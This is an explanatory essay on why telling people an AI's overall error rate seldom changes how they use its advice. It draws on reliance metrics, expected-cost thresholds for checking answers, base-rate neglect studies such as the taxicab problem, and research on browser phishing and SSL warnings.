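# Why telling people an AI's overall error rate seldom changes how they use its advice

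## What an overall error rate can tell someone deciding on one answer

An aggregate error rate is the share of an AI system's answers that are wrong over a whole set of cases. Providers often publish the share that is right instead, called the stated accuracy, so an error rate of 10% becomes an accuracy of 90%. Each figure is a base rate, which describes how common something is in a whole group before anyone knows anything about a single case. People who use these systems, however, must decide whether to act on the one answer in front of them.

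Disclosing an AI's overall error rate is easy, and the hope is that people will then use the system more carefully, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed eighteen studies of people taking advice from AI and found that general warnings that errors are possible had the weakest and most mixed effects. Part of the explanation is psychological and part is arithmetic. This section starts with the arithmetic, which shows that even a fully rational person would quite often change nothing on hearing the rate.

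### The person, the advice and the decision

Psychologists who study advice call the person who decides the judge and the source of the advice the advisor. In the standard experiment, the judge answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The first answer is needed to tell whether a judge who ends up agreeing with the advisor followed the advice or held the same view all along. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapts this experiment to AI, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models. In everyday use, many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, so their "first answer" is whatever they would have guessed or found by other means.

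In this literature, reliance means letting the advice determine the decision. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the advisor but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they took its recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing their decisions.

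Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source before acting on it) and reliance. A person may doubt an answer but use it anyway because checking is tedious, check it and miss the error, or reject it on a hunch without checking. All eighteen studies in the review deal with reliance, six with verification and only two with skepticism. So when a warning fails in an experiment, the researchers can seldom tell at which step it failed.

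### Where the figure reaches people

Some users see an accuracy figure, because a vendor may print a test score in its product documents. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set this duty to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I.

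Those instructions go to deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a hospital or a bank may have the accuracy figure while the employee reading a particular output never sees it. But the European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions to include more than an overall figure. They must also give known circumstances that can affect accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. This is close to a failure description, which states the kinds of case in which a system is often wrong.

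Ordinary chatbot users usually see a standing notice instead of an error rate. This is a fixed message that appears with every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Readers learn from it only that the error rate is above zero. Like an aggregate error rate, the notice is the same for every answer. A per-case uncertainty signal is a number, word or mark that varies between answers and indicates how likely each one is to be wrong.

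### Counting good and bad reliance

By a common definition, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports while noting that the field has no settled one, people rely appropriately when they agree with the AI where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turned this into two measures, which many later experiments use:

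- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Both measures range from 0 to 1 and exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

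In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 29.6% of their wrong first answers after right advice, and kept 71.9% of their right first answers against wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But when participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), so they may have been reluctant to change their answers whether or not the advice was right.

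*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that the correctness of the advice made no difference to whether people followed it. For the hotel reviews, the ratio is about 1.05. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants corrected 38.9% of their wrong answers and kept 69.5% of their right ones, which raises the ratio to about 1.27.

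Measuring only how often people correct wrong first answers (relative AI reliance), or only how often they keep right ones (relative self-reliance), can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations based on examples corrected more of their wrong first answers than participants who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they also gave up between 1 and 25% more of their right ones than participants who saw no explanation. Reporting only the corrections would have made the example-based explanations look like a success. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance, and sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. Eight counted how often people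 agreed with the AI and eight counted how often they switched to its answer, but neither count distinguishes good switches from bad ones.

A deeper fault of the common definition is that it grades each decision by how it turned out. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, its errors look just like its correct answers, and a user working alone would be right 60% of the time. She should always follow the AI. Over a hundred cases she will then accept about ten wrong answers, and each counts as over-reliance even though no other policy open to her would do better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the definition on similar grounds in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when the two disagree, and ask which level of reliance would bring the highest expected payoff. On this view, appropriate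 reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not when it is worse, given what the person could know at the time. The two measures are still useful for counting what people did, but less useful for deciding whether they were at fault.

### Whose answer to take

Suppose a person cares only about being right and has no way to check the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right on this case and *q* the probability that the person is. The person should follow the AI when *p* is greater than *q*.

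There is a wrinkle, because the choice arises only when the two answers differ, and a disagreement is itself evidence. On a yes-or-no question, if the AI and the person err independently, the probability that the AI is the one in the right is

p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

This exceeds one half exactly when *p* exceeds *q*, so the simple rule survives.

Suppose someone has a 65% chance of being right on every case. If the AI is right 80% of the time, it is right in about 68% of their disagreements. If she learns that its accuracy is actually 90%, that rises to 83%. She then has good reason to be more confident in the advice but no reason to act differently, since she should always take the AI's answer under either figure. She should change her policy only if she learns that the AI's accuracy is below 65%, in which case she should always keep her own answer. Schemmer and colleagues take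 the general rule from research on automation that when errors are random, one should always follow whichever party is better on average.

This argument is limited, though, because few people are equally good on every case. Suppose the same person answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She is right 55% of the time on 70 of them, 85% on another 20 and 95% on the last 10, and she knows which questions are which. Her overall accuracy is still 65%. If an AI is right on 80% of questions of every sort, she should defer to it on the 70 hard ones and keep her own answer on the other 30. If she then learns that the AI is right on 90%, she should defer on the middle 20 as well. The new figure should change her decisions only where her own confidence lies between 80% and 90%.

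Even then, her answers would change little. If errors are independent, she and the AI disagree on only four or five of those 20 questions, and deferring on them raises her score from 89.5 to 90.5 out of 100. An experimenter would need a large sample to detect this sensible response. The example also assumes that her confidence is well calibrated, meaning that she is right on about 85% of the questions where she feels 85% sure. If she is right on only 70% of them, she should have deferred before she heard the new figure.

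Guo and colleagues define a baseline as the score of someone who always follows either the AI or her own judgment, whichever is more accurate overall. Their benchmark is the score of someone who also makes the best use of whatever she can see in each case. In the example, the baseline is 80 right answers and the benchmark is 82.5 with the 80% AI, while with the 90% AI they are 90 and 90.5. Someone who knows her own and the AI's overall accuracy can reach the baseline, but she needs information about individual cases to do better.

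They then divide the gap between the benchmark and what people achieve into two losses. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases. (A signal's discrimination is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.) They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the US law-school admission test, and found that participants followed the AI more than they should have, but that nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. An overall error rate is mainly useful for deciding how often to follow the AI, and these participants had little to gain from changing that.

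An overall figure may sometimes also help people decide when to rely on the AI, although we wouldn't expect this from the simple model. In another reanalysis, this time of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found a smaller discrimination loss among people who saw the AI's accuracy than among people who saw its reasons as a heatmap over the text. They suggest that the accuracy figure carried information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which the heatmap lacked.

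### When a check is worth its cost

Most users can verify an answer instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Weather forecasting has a standard rule for this kind of decision. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, advises users to take protective action whenever the probability of a damaging event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent.

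Checking an AI's answer protects against the loss an error would cause. The average loss from leaving an answer unchecked is the probability of an error times the loss from that error. Checking is therefore worthwhile when this average loss outweighs the time, effort or money that checking takes.

Suppose the error rate is 5%, an error costs 100, and a check costs 10 and always finds the error. Checking an answer is worthwhile only if its risk of error is above a threshold of 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. Someone who knows only the overall rate has to treat every answer as a 5% risk, so she should check nothing and bear an average loss of 5 per case. Checking everything would cost her 10 per case. She should still check nothing if the provider announces a rate of 2% or 9% instead.

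If a signal marks one case in ten, the error rate might be 32% among the marked cases and 2% among the rest. The overall rate is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), but the rate for marked cases is well above the threshold and the rate for the others is well below it.

| Policy | Cost of checks per case | Cost of missed errors per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Check everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
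| Check a random tenth of cases | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Check only the marked tenth | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

In the third row, the disclosure makes people vaguely uneasy, so they check one answer in ten without knowing which ones to check. This leaves them slightly worse off than if they had ignored the disclosure. The same number of checks on the marked cases nearly halves the original loss. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result for automated systems in which one program checks the work of others. When the number of checks is fixed and each takes the same effort, the best policy is to check first where a check removes the most error.

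A signal is useful only if it moves some cases across the threshold for checking. If the marked cases had an error rate of 8% and the rest about 4.7%, the marks would correctly identify the riskier cases, but the right policy would still be to check nothing. Even a better signal leaves trade-offs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that use a fallible test requiring few resources to decide when to run a reliable test requiring many. Such systems have to limit wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and the number of reliable tests all at once, and making both kinds of mistake rare enough may require running the reliable test more often.

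Whether an overall rate matters depends on the numbers in the example. If an error costs 300 instead of 100, leaving a 5% risk unchecked costs 15 on average, which is more than a check costs, so a person with no other information should check every answer. The same published rate can therefore give a lawyer reason to check everything and someone planning dinner reason to check nothing. An unreliable check makes checking less worthwhile. If it catches only half of the errors and an error still costs 100, the threshold for checking doubles to 20%, though the marked cases, at 32%, are still worth checking.

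The length of a task also affects whether checking is worthwhile. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models people who supervise an AI through a sequence of steps, and weighs the risk of error against the burden of stopping to confirm. When each step is right 70% of the time or less, the best policy in the model is to confirm nearly every step, because errors compound. With a 5% error rate per step, the chance of at least one error is just under 10% after two steps and about 14% after three. Suppose one check at the end covers the whole chain, and an error anywhere in it would be ten times as bad as having to do the check. The check is then worthwhile once the chain has three or more steps.

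### What unchanged behaviour can mean

A person who reads that an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and carries on as before may have correctly worked out that the figure gives her no reason to change, or she may have skipped the sentence. Her behaviour alone doesn't show which. It is a mistake only if the figure should have moved her estimate of the assistant's error rate across one of two thresholds: her own chance of being wrong on the case, or the burden of a check divided by the loss from an error. An experimenter needs to know roughly where those thresholds lie before calling a disclosure a failure.

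It also helps to know whether the error rate changed the person's beliefs about the AI. In the simplest failure, her estimate of the AI's accuracy stays the same because she didn't take in the figure or didn't believe it. A clearer or more prominent message might help her.

People sometimes change their beliefs about an AI without changing how they use its advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an intervention that made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements an AI had produced. For the woman who is right 65% of the time, it is correct to keep using the AI's advice in the same way after hearing that it is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, because both figures are higher than her own. But someone who now believes the AI is less accurate than she is and still follows it is making a mistake, and repeating the figure more forcefully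 is unlikely to correct it.

The remaining possibility, that behaviour changes equally for right and wrong advice, is the easiest to mistake for success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations rather than error rates. Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Following the AI more often raises the overall score whenever most of its advice is right. Disclosing an error rate would normally make people follow the AI less often, which does harm if they still can't tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the person who is right 65% of the time is warned about the errors of a 90% accurate AI,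 and then overrules it in a random share of their disagreements. She loses nearly five right answers for every wrong one she avoids.

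## The taxicab problem: why group statistics lose to the details of a case

Base-rate neglect is one possible reason people ignore an error rate that should have changed their decisions. People tend to give a base rate too little weight when they know something about the individual case. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the early 1970s, mostly with short word problems, the best known of which is about a taxicab.

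### The problem and its answer

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) poses roughly this problem. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. One night a cab has a hit-and-run accident, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

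Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds before the testimony by the strength of the testimony. Before the witness speaks, the odds of Blue against Green are 15 to 85. He is four times as likely to say "Blue" of a Blue cab (80%) as of a Green one (20%). So the odds become

(15 ÷ 85) × (80 ÷ 20) = 12 ÷ 17,

which is a probability of 12 ÷ 29, or 41%.

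Counting cabs gives the same answer. Of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The other 85 are Green, and he would mistake 17 of those for Blue. He would therefore say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, so the cab was probably Green despite his testimony.

The usual answer is 80%, the witness's accuracy. In Bar-Hillel's *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), an early version of a well-known 1980 paper, 36% of participants gave exactly that figure and only about 10% came close to 41%. Yet people do use the proportion of cabs when they have no other information. Tversky and Kahneman found that almost everyone answers 15% when the witness is left out of the problem.

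### Engineers, lawyers and a worthless description

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) showed in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that the details of a case can lead people to disregard a group statistic, even when the details are useless. They told 85 people that a set of personality descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer.

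By Bayes' rule, a description that leads someone in the first group to estimate 50% should lead someone in the second to estimate about 84%. The average estimates were 50% and 55%. One description, of a man called Dick, mentioned his age, marriage, ability and popularity but nothing relevant to his profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%. When participants had no description, they answered 30% and 70%.

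Later experiments with uninformative descriptions gave mixed results. Tversky and Kahneman mention one in which people relied on the base rate alone, but say that in most of them the description weakened the base rate's effect without eliminating it.

A less famous experiment in the 1973 paper more closely resembles telling people an error rate. Participants read sketches of five schoolboys and ranked nine fields by how likely each boy was to be studying them years later as a graduate student. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that students like them get such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The group given the lower figure should have relied less on the sketches and more on how many students each field has, but their rankings were no closer to the sizes of the fields. They were less confident in their first choices, putting their chances of being right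 at 56% on average, compared with 70% in the other group. Even so, 56% is about twice the rate they had just been told. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because the rate described the participants' own guesses and not an adviser's answers.

### Why the details win

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge probability by resemblance. If Jack sounds like an engineer, people conclude that he probably is one, and they ignore the number of engineers in the sample because it doesn't affect how well he fits the description. Bar-Hillel pointed out that this can't explain the cab problem, which gives people no description to compare with a stereotype. She proposed that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem, base their judgment on the most relevant one, and combine two only when they seem equally relevant.

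Her experiments support this. In one version, two witnesses disagreed about the cab's colour. One was 80% accurate and the other 70%, and 26 of 27 participants answered between 50% and 60%. They still ignored the proportion of cabs, but they could evidently weigh one uncertain source against another. In another version, nobody saw the cab's colour, but the victim heard an intercom. 80% of the cabs of the rarer colour had one, compared with 20% of the others. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the median answer fell to 48%. How common intercoms are is a fact about the two fleets, so it seems no more relevant than their sizes.

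A base rate also seems more relevant when it suggests a cause. Tversky and Kahneman changed the problem so that the two companies were the same size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The median answer was now 60%, presumably because people inferred that Green's drivers were reckless, which counts against any particular Green cab. They also describe an experiment by Ajzen in which people judged whether a student had passed an exam. Estimates were 34 percentage points higher when people were told that 75% of the class had passed than when they were told that 75% had failed. The difference was 12 points when the percentages came only from how a researcher had picked students to interview. The effect varies with the story, though. Bar-Hillel tried five causal stories with the numbers of the cab problem, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%.

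On this account, telling people that an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong has less influence because it gives them no reason to think the answer on the screen is one of them. People asking about last month's events would have a reason if they were told that the assistant often gets such events wrong because it learned from older documents.

### Does the cab problem apply to AI advice?

People ignore the proportion of Blue cabs in the cab problem, but they do take into account the witness's 20% error rate. Bar-Hillel reports that when researchers lowered the witness's accuracy to 60% or 50%, the typical answer fell too. Since the witness is the adviser in this problem, the neglect of the Blue cabs doesn't imply that people will ignore an AI's error rate.

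If anything, people take the adviser's accuracy too literally. The witness is right 80% of the time overall, but he is right about 41% of the cabs he calls Blue and about 96% of the cabs he calls Green (68 of 71). Bar-Hillel describes the tempting but mistaken argument that his overall accuracy gives him an 80% chance of being right this time. Tversky and Kahneman cite a similar result from Harvard Medical School, where Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. A person with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%. Someone who applies an AI's overall error rate of 1 in 20 in the same way will be 95% sure of every answer, including a report of something very rare.

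The proportion of cabs corresponds most directly to the prevalence of whatever the AI reports, such as a disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which 46 people without medical training decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. The study found that this skew and the participants' neglect of each disease's prevalence reinforced each other. This is a danger of AI advice, but it has little to do with whether people heed an error rate.

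To explain why people might ignore an error rate, we have to apply the analogy differently. The group is now all of the system's answers, the base rate is the share that are wrong, and the text of the answer corresponds to Dick's description. People would then judge a fluent, detailed answer by its text instead of the error rate, even if wrong answers are just as fluent as right ones.

People could plausibly come to treat fluency as evidence that an answer is right. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes the cue-density effect, in which people judge a frequent cue to be a better predictor than a rare cue that predicts equally well. Nearly every chatbot answer is fluent and most are right, so users constantly see the two together.

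Testing this step would require an experiment that varies the stated error rate and the fullness of the answer separately. Some participants would see only the rate, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did when they had no description. If the analogy is right, these participants will base their estimates on the rate, while those who also see a polished answer will disregard it, even though the polish is unrelated to accuracy.

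Recent evidence is less direct. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when people had no reward for accuracy, access to an AI that was usually wrong made them much more confident and much less accurate. The paper suggests, as one interpretation that fits the data, that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond.

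Other evidence points the opposite way. Estimates in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggest that people gave AI recommendations more weight when they believed the AI was more accurate. They still clung to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. The paper notes that Agarwal and colleagues found the same failing in professional radiologists. In these experiments, the detail that outweighs the AI's overall accuracy may be the person's own impression of the case, and the result is under-reliance.

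The cab problem is striking because the base rate and the witness's report support opposite conclusions, whereas an AI's 5% error rate and a polished answer both favour accepting the answer. Someone who ignores the error rate may be 99% sure the answer is right instead of 95%, which matters only if a 5% risk of error would justify a check and a 1% risk would not.

A system's overall error rate and the details of a case conflict when a good system gives an odd-looking answer. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and 60% of its wrong answers look odd, as do 20% of its right ones. Among 100 answers, 3 wrong ones and 19 right ones will look odd, so an odd-looking answer has a 14% chance of being wrong (3 in 22). A person who neglects the base rate and treats right and wrong answers as equally common will put that chance at 75%. Base-rate neglect would then make her reject good advice. It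 leads to over-reliance mainly where a system is wrong more often than its answers make it seem.

### Was the neglect overstated?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. Even in the engineer and lawyer experiment, the small gap between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. According to Koehler, people use base rates more when they have learned them implicitly, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. A commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), describes the review as persuasive but possibly overstated.

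Base-rate neglect is easy to reproduce, but Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, observe that almost all of the evidence comes from problems with a very low base rate and a very accurate test. An error rate of 1 in 20 is low, but the way an answer looks is a poor test of whether it is wrong, so the size of the effect in the classic problems is a poor guide to how much users will neglect a disclosed error rate. Koehler's review implies that disclosing a rate of 1 in 20 should have some effect, and a larger one when users trust the figure and the answer itself gives them little to judge by.

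Koehler also doubted that ignoring a base rate is always a mistake, since real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer recalls that on his way to take an HIV test for an American green card, he wondered which base rate applied to him, because he belonged to several groups with different ones. A chatbot user has the same problem when she asks about local tax law, because the provider may have measured "wrong in 1 of 20" on general-knowledge questions. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argue that in the engineers and lawyers problem, the base rate matters only if someone drew the descriptions at random. Her question is not a random draw from the provider's test, so she may be right to discount the figure.

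### Counts instead of percentages

Another objection is that the classic problems present numbers in a form that people handle badly. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students fifteen problems, including the cab problem, either as probabilities or as natural frequencies. Natural frequencies are counts of cases as a person might meet them one by one, such as the 12 Blue cabs among the 29 that the witness calls Blue. The researchers counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was exactly right and the student's written working showed a suitable method.

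| Form of the numbers | Three figures given, as in the usual problems | Two figures given, already combined |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% Bayesian answers | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

They say this is because counts make the calculation easier. Someone working out 12 ÷ 29 does not need to remember that 15% of cabs are Blue, because the two counts already reflect it. Percentages of a group lack this advantage. In a second study, 15 students gave 60 Bayesian answers to problems that used percentages of a group and 66 to problems that used probabilities for a single person. Even with natural frequencies, at least half of the answers were not Bayesian.

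Stating the error rate as "1 of 20 answers" is unlikely to work much better than "5% of answers", because counts help people combine a base rate with evidence about the case, and a lone error rate comes with no such evidence. For counts to help, the provider would have to count errors separately for kinds of answers that users can tell apart. Suppose that of 100 answers, 20 cite no source and 3 of those are wrong, while 80 cite a source and 2 of those are wrong. The overall rate is still 1 in 20, but users can see that the risk of error is 15% for an answer without a source and 2.5% for an answer with one.

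### Rates people read about and rates they experience

Users also learn about errors by using the system, which may affect them differently from reading a number. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had 100 students choose between gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others learned about each gamble by clicking a button that drew sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before choosing one to play for money.

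In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled it. Over the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. People who read about a rare outcome (one with a probability of 20% or less) chose as if it were more likely than it was, while people who sampled chose as if it were less likely. One reason is that the samplers made so few draws, a median of 15 per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicted.

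If this carries over to AI advice, telling people that an AI is wrong in 1 of 20 answers should at first make them more careful than that rate warrants, which is the opposite of neglecting it. The effect should fade with use, because many people will go a while without noticing an error. A person who asks 15 questions of a system with a 5% error rate has a 46% chance of getting no wrong answers. If she notices only half of the errors, she has a 68% chance of noticing none.

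The prediction is uncertain because Hertwig and colleagues' participants had either the description or the experience, whereas a chatbot user may have both, and because a gamble, unlike a chatbot's answer, comes with no persuasive text. Experiments that tell users an AI's accuracy are a more direct test. But if Koehler is right that people make more use of base rates they have learned implicitly, many users of a fairly accurate system will act as if its error rate were zero, because they have seen no errors.

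## Browser security warnings: what makes people heed a warning

Users who rarely see a system fail may come to act as if it never does. An obvious remedy is to keep reminding them that it can. Researchers have learned a lot about such reminders from web browsers, which warn people before they open a dangerous page. Browser makers can count how many people turn back and how many continue, so the evidence covers millions of real decisions.

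### From noticing a warning to acting on it

Much of this research uses the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which the psychologist Michael Wogalter proposed. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, describe a warning as a message that goes from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label, to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the warning, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand and remember it, believe it, feel motivated to respond, and finally act. A failure at any stage can stop the process. The surroundings also matter, including the lighting, other text on the label and other people's involvement.

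The model is useful because failures at different stages need different remedies. Larger type may help people who overlook a warning, but it does not help those who read the warning and think it is mistaken.

### Passive warnings and warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, used these stages to find out why phishing warnings fail. Phishing is a scam in which a website imitates a trusted one to steal personal information. Sixty people in Pittsburgh took part in what they thought was a study of online shopping. They bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay, using their own email accounts and credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake message about the order, with a link to an imitation of the shop's login page.

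Ten participants saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, a small box that could take five seconds to appear. It offered no choices and vanished if the person was typing. Forty saw an interrupting warning, from either Internet Explorer or Firefox, that blocked the page until they chose to leave or continue. The last ten had no warning.

The passive warning made no measurable difference. Nine of the ten people in that group typed in their details, and so did nine of the ten without a warning. None of the 20 Firefox users did, compared with 9 of the 20 people who had Internet Explorer's interrupting warning. The researchers also recorded how far people got with the interrupting warnings:

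| | Firefox | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the warning | 20 | 19 |
| Read all of it | 13 | 10 |
| Understood what it meant | 17 | 10 |
| Understood their choices | 19 | 12 |
| Heeded it | 20 | 10 |

Participants used the browser they already had at home, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the table shows that people don't have to complete every stage. Seven Firefox users never finished reading the warning, but all of them left the site. Two Internet Explorer users closed the page without reading anything, clicked the link again, and repeated this four or five times because they thought the site was broken. Of the people who heeded a warning, 32% still believed the email was genuine and that leaving would cancel their order. A warning can evidently protect people who misunderstand it, if the obvious response is also the safe one.

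### What people do outside the laboratory

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user continues to the page. Malware warnings concern sites that spread harmful software. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is private and leads to the right site.

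| Type of warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, most participants ignored SSL warnings. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference partly to changes in the warnings and partly to the laboratory setting. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on AI advice may have the same problem when a wrong answer has no consequences for participants.

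The 37-point gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox users had to click three times to get past the warning and Chrome users only once, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84% made the third. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks to dismiss than Firefox's, yet more people dismissed them. Another possible cause is that Firefox's SSL warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

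Some of the gap may come from how the browsers counted warnings. Chrome did not let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate left out pages where people were probably more careful. This could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox's 33% is also less certain than the other figures because it is based on only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions.

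To test the role of design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tried six experimental SSL warnings in Chrome and measured 130,754 displays. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report that design accounted for a third to a half of the difference between the browsers. They then wrote a new warning for Chrome in short, plain sentences, with a bright blue button for leaving the page and a grey link for continuing. In surveys with 7,537 responses, people understood it little better than the old warnings. But after Google released it, the share of SSL warnings that Chrome users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

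This is a large improvement in safety but not in users' judgement. People who don't understand a warning can't tell a real attack from a false alarm, so the new design presumably turned them back from both. Browser makers can accept that because users usually lose little by leaving a page. They would lose much more if they were persuaded to reject more of an AI's answers, right and wrong alike.

### False alarms

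Some people who click through a warning have good reason to. A browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a badly configured server, and Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites set off a false warning. Malware and phishing warnings, by contrast, are nearly always right. In both browsers, people were most likely to ignore SSL warnings, which are the most often wrong. As with checking an AI's answer, turning back is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough to justify the inconvenience.

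People who have learned from false alarms to ignore warnings may then ignore accurate ones too. Internet Explorer used similar pages to warn about phishing and expired security certificates, which are often harmless. In Egelman and colleagues' study, half of the participants shown Internet Explorer's interrupting phishing warning thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox users. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those". All but three of the participants who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reserved a red background for malware and phishing warnings, partly so that the less reliable SSL warning wouldn't make people trust them less.

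Trust in a site can also lead people to ignore a warning. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that people clicked through varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt suggest that this happened because Chrome blocked a whole page if a single advertisement on it came from a dangerous source. When the page belonged to a well-known site, people may not have believed the warning.

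### How quickly people stop looking

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, even if it is always accurate. Psychologists call this habituation. Akhawe and Felt found signs of it in Chrome, where the most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings. People clicked through 82% of these, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings. People clicked through 57% of these, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. But an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so surprise, as well as rarity, may explain the difference.

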